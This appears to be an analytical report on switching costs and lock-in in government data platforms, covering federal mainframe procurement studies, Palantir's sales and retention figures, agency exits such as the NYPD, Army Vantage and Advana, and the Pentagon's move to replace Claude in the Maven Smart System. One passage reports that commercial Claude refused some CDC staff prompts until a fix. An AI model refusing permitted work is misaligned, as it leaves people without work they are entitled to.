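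*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) also surveys network effects, a related cause of dependence that arises when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Network effects connect different buyers, whereas switching costs connect one buyer's purchases over time. The Maven Smart System has both, and the formula leaves out what a headquarters would lose by giving up the shared map.

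### Why suppliers discount early

A supplier that expects to earn a premium later has a reason to offer a low price now. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer describe introductory offers and price wars as competition for this later market power. They argue that this can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer.

Suppose two suppliers bid for the agency's first contract, and each expects to collect later premiums worth $120 million in today's money. Either would rather give up $100 million of that at the start than lose the customer. As they bid against each other, the agency gets upfront discounts worth most of the premium it will pay later.

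The agency does not get this compensation if only one supplier bids, and it gets little if suppliers compete only for a pilot. A supplier can discount a $3 million pilot by at most $3 million, though it can also add free engineering work. The agency may also fail to foresee the premium, or one office may get the discount while another pays the premium later. The $1 chatbots that OpenAI and Anthropic offered to agencies in 2025 carry some of these risks.

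Even with a discount that fully repays it, the agency will stay with the worse product if a much better one appears in year three, unless the improvement is worth more than *S*.

The economist Oliver Williamson called the change from many bidders to one practical supplier the "fundamental transformation". It happens because both sides make investments that are worth little outside their relationship. The agency trains its staff on one product and the supplier's engineers learn how that agency works, so both lose something if the relationship ends. According to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an automated transcript, Palantir's twenty largest customers brought in an average of $146 million each over the previous twelve months. A customer of that size has some bargaining power even if leaving would be very expensive.

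### What the mainframe purchases showed

By the 1970s many federal offices had large collections of programs that ran on only one manufacturer's computers. GAO's *Millions In Savings Possible In Converting Programs From One Computer To Another* (1977) estimated that the government spent more than $450 million a year converting programs between computers and could save over $100 million of that.

GAO (1980) examined six purchases in which an agency held a competition and had to convert its programs. All six installations had underestimated the time and money the conversion would take. GAO recalculated each decision with fuller conversion costs. In two cases the incumbent would have won, and in one the new supplier was still cheaper. In the other three the incumbent was not a realistic choice, because it had declined to bid, had stopped making computers or had failed to qualify.

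Switching costs would therefore have reversed two of the three decisions in which the incumbent was a real option. The six cases also include one in which a cheaper rival won despite switching costs, but they are too few to give a general rate. GAO put the avoidable cost of the six purchases at about $5.1 million. It blamed the bad estimates mainly on inexperience, since an installation might convert its programs only once in eight years, and the people who did it last might have left by then.

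The economist Shane Greenstein (1990) used a much larger set of purchases in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*. He compared successive government inventories to work out which mainframes each federal office had acquired between 1972 and 1983. Among offices that had previously bought from only one supplier, 84 per cent of those with Honeywell machines chose Honeywell again, compared with 73 per cent for Univac and 56 per cent for IBM. By contrast, about 90 per cent of IBM's private customers stayed with it.

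Simple loyalty rates don't allow for differences in what offices needed. Greenstein therefore fitted a statistical model, a multinomial logit, to 559 purchases from the five largest suppliers. The model gives each supplier *j* a score *u*ⱼ for each purchase and converts the scores into probabilities:

Pr(*j*) = exp(*u*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ).

A supplier's score depends on whether the office already has one of its systems, how old the newest one is and how much the office has invested in that supplier's equipment. The model also accounts for the office's characteristics, such as the size of the computer it wants and which military service it belongs to. Greenstein estimated the weights that best matched the purchases offices made.

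In his fullest model, having a system on site added 2.84 to a supplier's score. For a supplier other than IBM with a new machine on site, this multiplies its odds of being chosen over any given rival by about 17, though the true multiple could plausibly be from 6 to 50.

IBM's advantage depended on which of its machines an office already had. The 1400 series, from the early 1960s, was poorly compatible with IBM's later 360 and 370 families. An office with a 1400 would have to redesign its programs or run them inefficiently on a newer IBM machine, so staying with IBM saved it little. An office with a 360 or 370 could buy a larger IBM computer and keep its programs.

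Greenstein's estimates imply the following chances, if all five suppliers were otherwise equally attractive and the office's newest machine was three years old:

| What the office already had | Chance that it chose the same supplier again |
|---|---|
| No system | 20 per cent for each supplier |
| A system from a supplier other than IBM | 71 per cent |
| An IBM 360 or 370 | 68 per cent |
| Only an older IBM system | 17 per cent |

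This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study that switching costs mattered. IBM had the same reputation and sales force in both groups, but it kept its advantage only where staying with IBM let an office avoid a difficult conversion. But the two groups may have differed in other ways. An office still using a machine from the early 1960s might have had less money or unusual needs.

Politics also complicates the result. Under a 1965 law, the General Services Administration (GSA) supervised large computer purchases. Many people in government believed that the law's sponsor, Congressman Jack Brooks, wanted agencies to buy less from IBM. Greenstein concluded that incompatible product lines harmed IBM at least as much as any bias in the purchasing process. He also warned that his figures could not separate switching costs from an office's satisfaction with its supplier.

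Greenstein also found that once a supplier had a system on site, the size of the office's investment made little further difference, contrary to the common idea that dependence grows with every dollar spent. He suggested that the main switching costs might come from one-off tasks, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. Alternatively, switching costs may have been less important than people thought. Data platforms may differ because each new application adds to what a customer would have to rebuild, but spending is still a poor measure of how hard it would be for the customer to leave.

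Greenstein's later findings were similarly mixed. *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (Greenstein, 1995) concluded from agencies' own studies that the mainframes of the late 1970s had many of the features of lock-in, but that many other factors also mattered. *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (Greenstein, 1995), which examined when agencies skip competition, found that an agency's choice of procedure depended partly on its experience with the incumbent vendor.

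Compatibility can also influence what suppliers sell. *The Effects of Compatibility on Buyer Behavior*, a study of the network router and switch market from 1996 to 1998, concludes that suppliers had strong incentives to offer broad product lines. A customer who has one company's equipment has a reason to buy other products from that company, if it makes them. Palantir sells four products, which customers can buy together, so it has the same opportunity to sell more to existing customers.

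### Should an agency count switching costs when it compares bids?

GAO thought agencies should add conversion costs to a rival's bid, so that they would choose the computer with the lowest total cost. GSA had given these costs little weight, but after a long debate it adopted a policy around 1980 of estimating them and adding them to the bid of any supplier whose computer was incompatible with the office's programs.

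Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, showed that adding switching costs to a rival's bid can cost the government money because suppliers adjust their bids, even though the practice seems obviously right for a single purchase. If an incumbent knows the government will add $2 million to its rival's bid, it can raise its own bid by almost $2 million and still win.

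Their model has two suppliers of identical computers, one of which has lower costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs company A $10 million to supply an office and company B $11 million. Ten offices need a new computer, and each would spend $2 million to switch suppliers. Nine of them now use A, and one uses B.

If the government ignores switching costs, A has to bid just under $11 million to beat B. A wins all ten offices for about $110 million, and the office that used B spends $2 million on switching, which brings the total to about $112 million. If the government counts switching costs, A can charge its nine existing customers almost $13 million each, because B's bid of $11 million now counts as $13 million. B can keep its own customer at almost $12 million for the same reason, and the government pays about $129 million in total.

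| | Government ignores switching costs | Government counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Nine offices use A, which has lower costs | $112 million | $129 million |
| Nine offices use B, which has higher costs | $128 million | $121 million |

Ignoring switching costs saves money in the first row because it forces A to compete for offices that would otherwise be reluctant to leave. It wastes money in the second because nine offices have to switch. The better rule therefore depends on whether most offices already use the supplier with lower costs. Sometimes the government does best by counting only part of the switching costs. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's illustrations, where offices were evenly divided between the two suppliers, the best share to count was 21.5 per cent.

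This works only if the government keeps to its rule after it sees the bids. An office that uses B will object to moving, and will often be right from its own point of view, because it bears the disruption while the savings from lower bids go to the whole government. Even a well-designed rule would produce complaints about unnecessary switching, so such complaints are weak evidence against ignoring switching costs.

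The model is too simple to apply directly to data platforms. It assumes identical products, two willing bidders and costs that everyone knows, but platforms differ in quality and agencies have to guess what moving would cost. An agency that prefers its current supplier can also exaggerate that cost. Still, the central argument applies to the sole-source rule for follow-on work, which treats high switching costs as a reason not to hold a competition. An official may be right that moving a particular contract would waste money, but a supplier that can count on this reasoning has less need to keep its price down.

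### How Palantir wins and keeps companies

Federal buyers answer to Congress and follow procurement law. Companies can choose a platform without these constraints, so their decisions might be a better guide to what the product is worth. Before listing its shares in 2020, Palantir published a prospectus that described three stages in its approach to such customers, which it called acquire, expand and scale.

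In the first stage, Palantir ran short pilots at little or no cost to the customer and lost money on them. In the second, it invested more in the account to increase use of the software, often at a loss. By the third, its costs had fallen relative to what the customer paid, and the account became profitable. The theory of early discounts predicts this pattern, but one would also expect it without any lock-in, because connecting a customer's data takes the most work at the beginning.

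Since 2023 Palantir has used short workshops, which it calls boot camps, to begin this process. Over one to five days, the customer's staff build a first application on their own data with help from Palantir engineers. A recent version, the "agent camp", led an apparel company to sign up for a pilot. Palantir's executives gave that example and three others in November 2026:

| Customer | Price of pilot | Annual value of later contract |
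|---|---|---|
| Industrial materials company | Nearly $3 million | $29 million |
| Sports company | $1.6 million | About $21 million |
| Home appliance company | $1 million | $3 million, then $15 million |
| Apparel company | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

The later contracts are together worth more than nine times as much as the pilots, but this exaggerates the increase in spending because a pilot may last only a few months. If each pilot lasted three months, the customers were already spending at a rate of about $32 million a year, and the new contracts would have raised that to about $76 million. Palantir also chose which customers to mention, and gave no figure for pilots that did not lead to further contracts.

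Palantir now uses customers' worries about dependence in its sales pitch. According to StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the previous quarter's call, customers at boot camps wanted to know how to protect what makes their business distinctive and keep their data from leaking. Palantir sells them "sovereign AI", meaning that the customer controls its data and the models trained on that data.

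This may reduce a customer's dependence on an AI company, but it does little to reduce the cost of leaving Palantir. 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a fuller Chinese transcript of the November call, quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that the basic unit of a business is the workflow rather than the individual worker. His example was the insurer AIG, which has automated its underwriting of complex commercial policies on Palantir's AIP. A company that left Palantir would have to rebuild workflows like this one, and rebuilding applications was the largest cost in the invented example above.

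### What the retention figure measures

Palantir's net dollar retention, a common measure of whether existing customers spend more or less over time, was 165 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier it was 134 per cent, according to Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The usual formula, over twelve months, is:

net dollar retention = (this year's revenue from customers that also paid last year, including those that have since left) ÷ (last year's revenue from the same customers) × 100.

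The calculation excludes new customers and counts revenue from customers that have left as zero. A result of 165 per cent means that last year's customers, as a group, now pay 65 per cent more.

The figure is a poor measure of how many of them stayed. Suppose ten customers paid $10 million each last year. If half of them left and the other five increased their spending to $33 million each, revenue from the group would rise from $100 million to $165 million, and net dollar retention would be 165 per cent. Nothing suggests that Palantir loses customers at anything like that rate. The number of its US commercial customers rose by 29 per cent in a year to 686, but that is also a net figure, so some customers may have left.

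Timing can also inflate the retention figure. A company that signed up in July 2025 and paid $1 million a month would have paid $3 million in the year to September 2025 and $12 million in the following year, so its spending would appear to have quadrupled even though its monthly payment hadn't changed. Webull's summary attributes part of the 2025 increase in retention to recently acquired customers, which suggests that Palantir's figure includes this effect. Spending has still risen sharply, with revenue per US commercial customer up 88 per cent in the year to September 2026.

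Contract terms don't explain why many of Palantir's customers stay. The company warns investors in its annual reports that many customers can terminate their contracts for convenience, meaning without giving a reason. At the end of September 2026, its contracts had a remaining value of $13.4 billion if every customer took up its options and none cancelled. Only $4.9 billion of that counted as remaining performance obligations, an accounting measure that mostly covers firm commitments. The other $8.5 billion includes optional years, contracts that customers can cancel and some short contracts.

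### Customers that praised Palantir and customers that left

Several companies have described benefits from the software. Palantir's executives quoted Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models, as saying that it could not have started training a small model on its own decisions "until we built the workflows in Palantir". McCarthy Building Companies, a construction firm, expects to save 30,000 hours a year, about the work of 15 full-time employees, by using AI to turn project requirements into contract language. Tampa General, a Florida hospital, worked with Palantir to make a model respond 22 times faster and perform 7 per cent better on a measure Palantir did not specify.

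These claims are specific and come from identifiable customers, so they are more useful than anonymous praise. However, they reached investors through Palantir, the seller, and McCarthy's saving is a forecast. Nvidia is an unusual source because it supplies the open models that McCarthy and Tampa General use, so it gains when Palantir's customers do more with AI. Sankar acknowledged that some customers struggle, and said that those with the most trouble focus narrowly on cutting costs. That may be true, but it also blames the customers.

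BuzzFeed News reported in May 2016, from internal Palantir documents, that three other customers, Coca-Cola, American Express and Nasdaq, had all left in little more than a year. Some customers had objected to the price, which could exceed $1 million a month. These three companies could afford to stay, so they presumably decided the software was not worth the price. Their departures show that a large customer could leave, at least at that stage. They are weaker evidence about whether a company that has run its factories on Foundry for ten years could leave, and Palantir's software has changed a great deal since 2016.

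A different group of customers has almost disappeared. In 2021 Palantir bought shares in young companies that agreed in return to buy its software. Revenue from these "strategic commercial contracts" was only about $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and Palantir expects none after the end of the year. Because several of the companies went bankrupt, the decline is not a reliable measure of whether they liked the product, but it does show that a signed contract is poor evidence of demand when the seller has also invested in the buyer.

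### How to tell lock-in from satisfaction

The formula for switching costs helps separate two explanations for a renewal, satisfaction and lock-in. Let *V* be what a customer gains each year from its current platform after paying for it, and *W* what it would gain from the best alternative. The customer stays if *V* + *S* / *A* is at least as large as *W*. It counts as satisfied if *V* is at least as large as *W*, and as locked in if *V* is smaller than *W* but the difference is too small to cover the cost of moving.

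Take three customers that would each face a switching cost of $120 million, equivalent to $27.7 million a year:

| Customer | Gain from current platform | Gain from best alternative | With *S* at $120 million | With *S* at $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $90 million | Stays | Stays |
| Second | $80 million | $100 million | Stays | Leaves |
| Third | $60 million | $100 million | Leaves | Leaves |

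The first customer is satisfied and the second is locked in, but both renew and may even spend more, so their retention figures could be identical. They would behave differently only if moving became cheaper. At $13.9 million a year, the second customer would gain $20 million by leaving, and would do so unless its supplier cut the price or improved the product.

Researchers therefore need a case in which switching costs change but the product's quality doesn't. IBM's incompatible machines nearly provided one. Researchers would have a similar opportunity if a platform supplier replaced an old product with one that required customers to rebuild their applications, or if a new export tool made it much easier to move those applications elsewhere. Staying with the supplier after such a change would be better evidence of satisfaction than an ordinary renewal.

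If long-standing customers pay more than new ones for the same software and support, the supplier is probably taking advantage of their switching costs. The comparison has to allow for volume discounts and for the extra work that old, complicated systems require. High profits alone are not enough to show that customers are locked in. Palantir's operating profit was 47 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with captive customers but also with an excellent product and low costs.

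The most practical evidence comes from new projects. When a customer starts work that doesn't depend on its existing data, it can choose any supplier on nearly equal terms. If it compares suppliers fairly and picks the same company again, it probably likes the product. Buying the platform for a second department that shares data with the first is more ambiguous evidence, because the existing connections give the incumbent an advantage.

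By this standard, some of Palantir's growth is good evidence of satisfaction. The home appliance company increased its spending from $3 million to $15 million a year within months of its pilot, too soon to have built up years of applications and trained staff. It may have been too optimistic, but it was probably not locked in. Renewals by customers of five or ten years are harder to interpret, and Palantir's overall retention figure of 165 per cent combines them with new accounts that are still growing. Separate figures for each year's new customers, showing how many later left and how prices changed at renewal, would be more useful.

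## What happened when agencies tried to leave or build their own

In 2017 the New York Police Department (NYPD) was preparing to drop Palantir after at least five years as a customer, and the two sides disagreed about what the department could take with it.

### Two departures in New York City

The New York police used Palantir's software to combine arrest records, licence-plate readings and parking tickets, and to graph the connections between people and crimes. The main account of the department's dispute with Palantir, BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*, relies on internal Palantir emails and unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the department wanted a system that was cheaper, easier to use and more fully under its control. Palantir's price was $3.5 million a year in 2015, according to one email.

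The department began building a replacement, Cobalt, in the summer of 2016 by combining IBM products with its own software. In February 2017 it announced internally that it would switch by the start of July, about a year after work began. BuzzFeed gives no price for Cobalt, so the saving is only what the police expected.

The dispute was about the analysis, not the original records. If a detective had used Palantir to link a phone number in one arrest report to a car in another, both reports would remain available as ordinary records after the move, but that link might exist only in Palantir's software.

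In February the police asked for a copy of this analysis and a key for translating it into Cobalt's format. Palantir delivered a file in May but withheld the key, arguing that it would expose its intellectual property. The police then asked Palantir to do the translation itself. The June file was readable, but the department found only the data it had originally put in. Palantir said of its customers that "their data and analysis are available to them at all times" in an open format. The NYPD declined to comment, so its account comes from the unnamed sources.

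Both accounts could be partly true, because a file in an open format can still be of little use if nobody explains how its parts fit together. BuzzFeed published its report days before the planned switch, too early to establish whether the police eventually got their analysis.

Customers who cancelled kept a perpetual licence to Palantir's software, so detectives could still look up old cases in it. But they would have to switch between two systems, with no upgrades, and no support if the older one failed.

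The NYPD could also leave Palantir more easily than most customers could. Palantir had far fewer staff there than at the Los Angeles police, and its employees complained in 2015 that they had "little exposure to the top brass". One said the chief of detectives considered the product "a cool tool, but that's about it". David Cohen, a former deputy commissioner, called it instrumental in preventing terrorist attacks, but he had left the department in 2013 and was receiving a stipend from Palantir. A police force that had built its daily work around the software would have had more to replace.

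New York's public hospitals used Palantir for the narrower job of helping them bill Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and other public benefits. The hospitals said the software made their billing more efficient, which it did partly by scanning patients' notes automatically. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the contract, which had cost almost $4 million since 2023, was ending. The hospitals presumably keep the notes and bills in their own systems, so they may have had little to move apart from the rules for spotting a missed charge. Activists had protested against the contract, and political pressure can end a contract even when the software works well.

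### The Army's plan to replace Vantage

The Army planned to replace Vantage, its Palantir platform for logistics and readiness data, but later ordered every command to move onto Vantage. Palantir had won a $458 million agreement for the platform in late 2019. By November 2022 it had more than 30,000 datasets and 43,000 active accounts, according to Inside Defense.

The Army wanted to stop relying on one supplier. Its under secretary, Gabe Camarillo, said several companies would get a place on the platform at the next competition, Breaking Defense reported. ExecutiveGov describes a request for information about a successor, Army Data Platform 2.0, which was to be part of a "data mesh", in which each part of an organisation looks after its own data and publishes it in a form others can use.

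In December 2023 the Army instead extended Palantir's work on Vantage for a year, at a total value of up to $115 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir to continue operating US Army Vantage program*. A year later it signed with Palantir again, for up to four years. Defense One's *Army eyes data platform upgrade for 2025* (2024) puts the price at $400.7 million and the ceiling at $618.8 million. Army officials said they had to support roughly 100,000 users while they planned the successor, and that users would get no new features.

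The Army awarded the 2024 contract without competition because, according to the award notice reproduced by HigherGov (2024), Palantir was the only supplier, had no authorised resellers and held proprietary rights. As with the later enterprise agreement, this did not establish whether another company's software could do the job.

The Army wrote an exit into the contract. After the first 12 months, it could extend the work by six months at a time, up to six times, so it could stop every six months. It also required that all data, workflows and visualisations move to the successor. This went further than anything the NYPD had asked for, since workflows and visualisations are among the hardest parts of a Palantir system to move.

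In September 2025 the Army changed direction and ordered its commands to move their data to Vantage. The order, *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (Garciga, 2025), gave them 90 days to write a transition plan and until 31 March 2026 to finish the move. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Directs Full Data Migration to Vantage to Boost Readiness, AI Integration*, the order covers business and readiness data, and its aims include better governance and faster adoption of AI.

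The difficulty of replacing Vantage could explain the reversal. Palantir said in 2024 that Vantage drew on more than 180 data sources. The Army would have had to reconnect them all and retrain its users. But the Army may also have decided that one shared platform was better than many separate ones, whoever supplied it. Commands that had built their own tools now had to rebuild them in Vantage or give them up. The order could also affect independent checks such as the logistics command's readiness dashboards, which use Microsoft software.

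The lower price suggests that the Army kept some bargaining power. Its one-year Vantage order under the enterprise agreement, in December 2025, was worth up to $68.9 million, nearly a third less than the 2024 contract's average of about $100 million a year. The difference could be a volume discount, or the newer order could cover less work.

### How the Pentagon built Advana

Advana, the Defense Department's own platform, began as a tool for tracing the department's spending. The department's financial records were spread across thousands of business systems that mostly could not exchange data, so the comptroller's office built the Universe of Transactions to bring the records together. Collibra, a software company that promotes its work on the project, says officials then realised the same method would work for other kinds of data. They renamed the tool Advana, short for "advancing analytics",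 in 2018.

In 2021 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won a five-year contract, which it valued at $674 million, to maintain and expand Advana. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) reports that the platform had some 20,000 users in 42 organisations within months, and more than 72,000 by 2023. American troops used it to work with European partners on munitions deliveries to Ukraine. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general criticised parts of the military for adopting it too slowly.

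Leaders had pushed their staff hard to use Advana, so the number of users partly reflects that pressure. Still, use grew beyond what the system could handle. In June 2024 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), which had taken over the platform, paused development to strengthen the underlying architecture. It also planned to split Advana into two connected parts, one for urgent and often classified military work and the other for less urgent business records.

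### Open DAGIR and the cancelled competition

A month before the pause, the CDAO had announced a plan to bring more suppliers onto its platforms. The Department of War's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities* calls the plan Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories, or Open DAGIR. It was meant to let companies combine their products while the government kept ownership of its data and the companies kept their intellectual property.

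Breaking Defense's *Open DAGIR* (2024) explains how the plan divided military command software into three layers:

- **Data infrastructure.** The government owns and controls the data, and Palantir builds and runs the software that manages them.
- **Mature applications.** The department buys licences for proven products that it expects to use for years, such as the Maven Smart System.
- **Competing applications.** Companies of any size bid to meet a command's particular need, usually under an other transaction agreement.

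Suppose a command in the Pacific needed a tool to track fuel. It could hold a small competition, connect the winning product to the existing data and drop it a year later without rebuilding the underlying systems. If the tool proved useful everywhere, the department could buy it as a mature application.

Under this arrangement, many companies compete to build new applications, but only one operates the underlying data. Breaking Defense points out that the government could in theory replace Palantir as the data operator too, although each new application would make this harder.

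The department used Open DAGIR to buy from other companies. In December 2024 Anduril won a $100 million production award under the plan, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril Secures $100M Award to Scale Tactical Data Mesh System* (2024). Its system lets units in the field exchange data without sending it through a central headquarters. The next month CDAO (2025) announced that Advana would move from its single contract to one shared by several suppliers. The department had proposed spending up to $15 billion on this over ten years.

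The competition never took place. DefenseScoop's *Future of Advana data platform unclear* (2025) reports that the department cancelled the draft in July 2025. By then the CDAO had lost nearly 60 per cent of its workers, including two of its top architects, after the Trump administration set out to shrink the civilian workforce. One defence official told Defense One that the number of contracted staff had fallen by 80 per cent.

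A person familiar with the matter disputed part of this account, saying contractor numbers had fallen because of normal changes between contracts. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded". But current and former officials said promised upgrades kept slipping and some offices had started keeping data to themselves again. A few had gone back to phone calls and emails. These users were using Advana less, although no one had decided to replace it.

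### From Advana to the War Data Platform

In January 2026 Feinberg divided Advana into three programmes in a memo, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (Department of War, 2026). The first was the shared data layer, renamed the War Data Platform. The second, Advana for Financial Management, would support the department's audit, and the third would deal with the remaining applications. Officials had 60 days to review every application and move or shut down those that did not help with the audit or other critical work.

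Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that many of Advana's tools were valuable to their users but might not serve the whole department. An office could therefore lose a tool it relied on, even though no supplier had withdrawn it. But the CDAO decided to move at least one tool, the defence policy search application GAMECHANGER, to the department's AI portal, GenAI.mil, where Stanley said it would be easier to reach (Smith, 2026, *CDAO to Move GAMECHANGER Policy Search Tool Onto GenAI.mil*).

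Auditors found serious weaknesses in Advana's financial controls for fiscal 2025 and issued an adverse opinion, meaning that other auditors could not rely on those controls. A senior official confirmed the result to DefenseScoop (*Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*). The Pentagon's financial report for that year was the first since the platform began that did not mention Advana. The official said the department was trying to be more concise.

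DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) counts 437 source systems for Advana, 387 of them non-financial. For 78 of those, the CDAO had no agreement on who was responsible for the data. It also had no general check that non-financial data arrived complete and accurate. If a depot's system reported 10,000 missiles instead of 1,000, Advana would catch the mistake only if someone had set up a check for that system.

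The auditors also checked 29 people who could change how data entered the platform and found that 26 lacked adequate paperwork for that access. Fourteen of the forms belonged to contractors whose authorisation had passed its expiry date, in one case in 2019, though the auditors did not test whether those contractors had received extensions. CDAO officials blamed some of the problems on staff shortages and turnover. The department said it reviewed this group's access every month, but the inspector general considered only two of the 12 recommendations resolved.

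The Department of War has since announced a clean opinion on the War Data Platform's financial controls for the period from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. This means the department repaired an important part of its own platform fairly quickly once it made the audit a priority. The opinion is consistent with the inspector general's findings, which concerned non-financial data and access forms checked in April 2025.

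### Did owning the platform remove dependence?

Because the department owned the platform, it could change its main contractor and keep using the platform. In June 2026 the government chose Accenture Federal Services to integrate the War Data Platform, under a contract worth up to $821 million over five years. More than 50 companies were eligible to compete, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026), whereas only Palantir could have won the 2024 Vantage contract. Booz Allen's contract was due to run until early 2027, leaving several months for a handover.

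A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the department had hired "the same type of firm, and many of the same characters", that had caused the earlier problems. At least two former CDAO officials now work for Accenture. The official also objected to paying a consultancy for its labour when government policy favoured fixed prices and commercial products. The Pentagon replied that the contract rewards measurable results, with the first due within six months, and that it would move to fixed prices after the first year.

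The platform also depends on commercial software. *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Shawn Lennon, a senior finance official, as saying that Databricks software is "at the core" and brings in data from 70 critical financial systems. The department then uses Palantir's Foundry to reconcile the transactions, so the government's main alternative to Palantir still relies partly on Palantir's software.

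Because Foundry handles only the reconciliation, the department could look for another tool for that task while Databricks continued to collect the data, but it would have to rewrite the rules that match transactions. That would be difficult to do soon, because the Pentagon has failed eight times to get a clean audit of the whole department and wants one for fiscal 2028. Jules Hurst, its comptroller, said there was no time to modernise all the old accounting systems first, so auditors will work from copies of the data on the platform.

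There is less public evidence about the cloud host. The inspector general cites an access policy for "Advana GovCloud", and GovCloud is Amazon's name for its government cloud regions, so Amazon probably hosts at least part of the platform. Advana held 65.7 petabytes of data in May 2025. Copying that to another host at a steady 10 gigabits a second would alone take about 20 months, although several parallel connections could shorten that.

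It is also unclear whether owning a platform is cheaper. Each figure below is a contract's value divided evenly over its years.

| | Advana (Booz Allen, 2021) | Vantage (Palantir, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Average contract value per year | $135 million | $100 million |
| Users | 72,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost per user | About $1,900 | About $1,000 |
| Data sources | 437 | 180 |
| Cost per data source | About $310,000 | About $560,000 |

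Vantage looks cheaper per user, but Advana cheaper per data source. Neither comparison is reliable, because the counts come from different years and the Booz Allen contract may leave out cloud and software costs. The figures therefore do not show that either approach generally saves money.

Advana's most damaging shortage was of experts. The department owned the platform and its data in 2025, but upgrades stalled when the experts left. Connecting one new data source to train an AI system can take months of security review, and someone has to know which of hundreds of systems holds the right records. A commercial supplier would have needed some of the same government experts, but it could have kept its own engineers working on the software.

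According to Defense One, Stanley said at a cybersecurity conference in Washington in September 2026 that he would rather pay for a licence than own software, because the supplier then takes care of development. Licensing is a sensible way to avoid some of Advana's problems, but it also leaves the department with fewer engineers who know how to run a replacement, unless it trains them.

### What could move

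These four cases are a small, non-random sample. Agencies rarely announce that they have changed software, so successful exits may go unreported. According to Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD’s Lack of Transparency*, neither the public nor the City Council knew about the police department's dispute until the press reported it. If Palantir had supplied a file that satisfied the police, the move might never have become news. Agencies that wanted to leave but gave up before telling anyone would also be missing from the record.

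Some entries in the table are inferences from what each organisation kept or planned to replace.

| Attempt | Moved or stayed available easily | Needed rebuilding | Lost or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYPD: Palantir to Cobalt | Original police records | Analysis software | Past analysis, which Palantir said was available and the police said was missing |
| New York hospitals: end of Palantir contract | Probably patient notes and bills | Possibly the billing checks | Automatic scanning of notes, unless the hospitals replaced it |
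| Army: Vantage to a successor | Nothing known to have moved | Data connections, workflows and screens, had the move gone ahead | The plan for several suppliers |
| Defense Department: Advana to War Data Platform | Data already on the platform | The shared data layer and some applications | Expert staff, and applications that failed the review |

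## Replacing the AI model inside the platform

In February 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Anthropic's language model, Claude, from the Maven Smart System (MSS) and keep the rest of the system. The Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over what the military could use Claude for. Replacing a model should be easier than leaving Palantir, because the data connections, screens and order buttons can stay in place. This episode is the best available test of how much easier.

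### How Claude reached classified networks

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its AIP product. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, and Claude handled language tasks in MSS, such as document search. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from the detection models, but CSIS does not explain how either figure was measured.

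Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models. MSS users had far less choice, because a model needs security approval and substantial engineering before it can run on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's route through this process. It says that the department vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The department's 2025 agreements with four AI companies did not give MSS four working models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not easily enable other models.

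A supplier can limit how its model is used by training it to refuse certain requests, running software that monitors and blocks them, or writing restrictions into the contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. The military mostly used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its monitoring software could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the prompts. The two restrictions that caused the dispute existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

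### The disagreement over terms

In autumn 2025 the department was negotiating to put Claude on its AI portal, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an agency that has lawfully bought smartphone location data could use a model to describe the habits of millions of people, a task that would take analysts far too long.

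The Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The Pentagon also objected to a company having a say in military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. A commander could hardly wait for that call during an operation. Amodei replied that military decisions belonged to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

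The department and Anthropic could have agreed about every current use of Claude and still disagreed about who could change the rules later. The department can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, but it would need Anthropic's consent to change a restriction in the contract.

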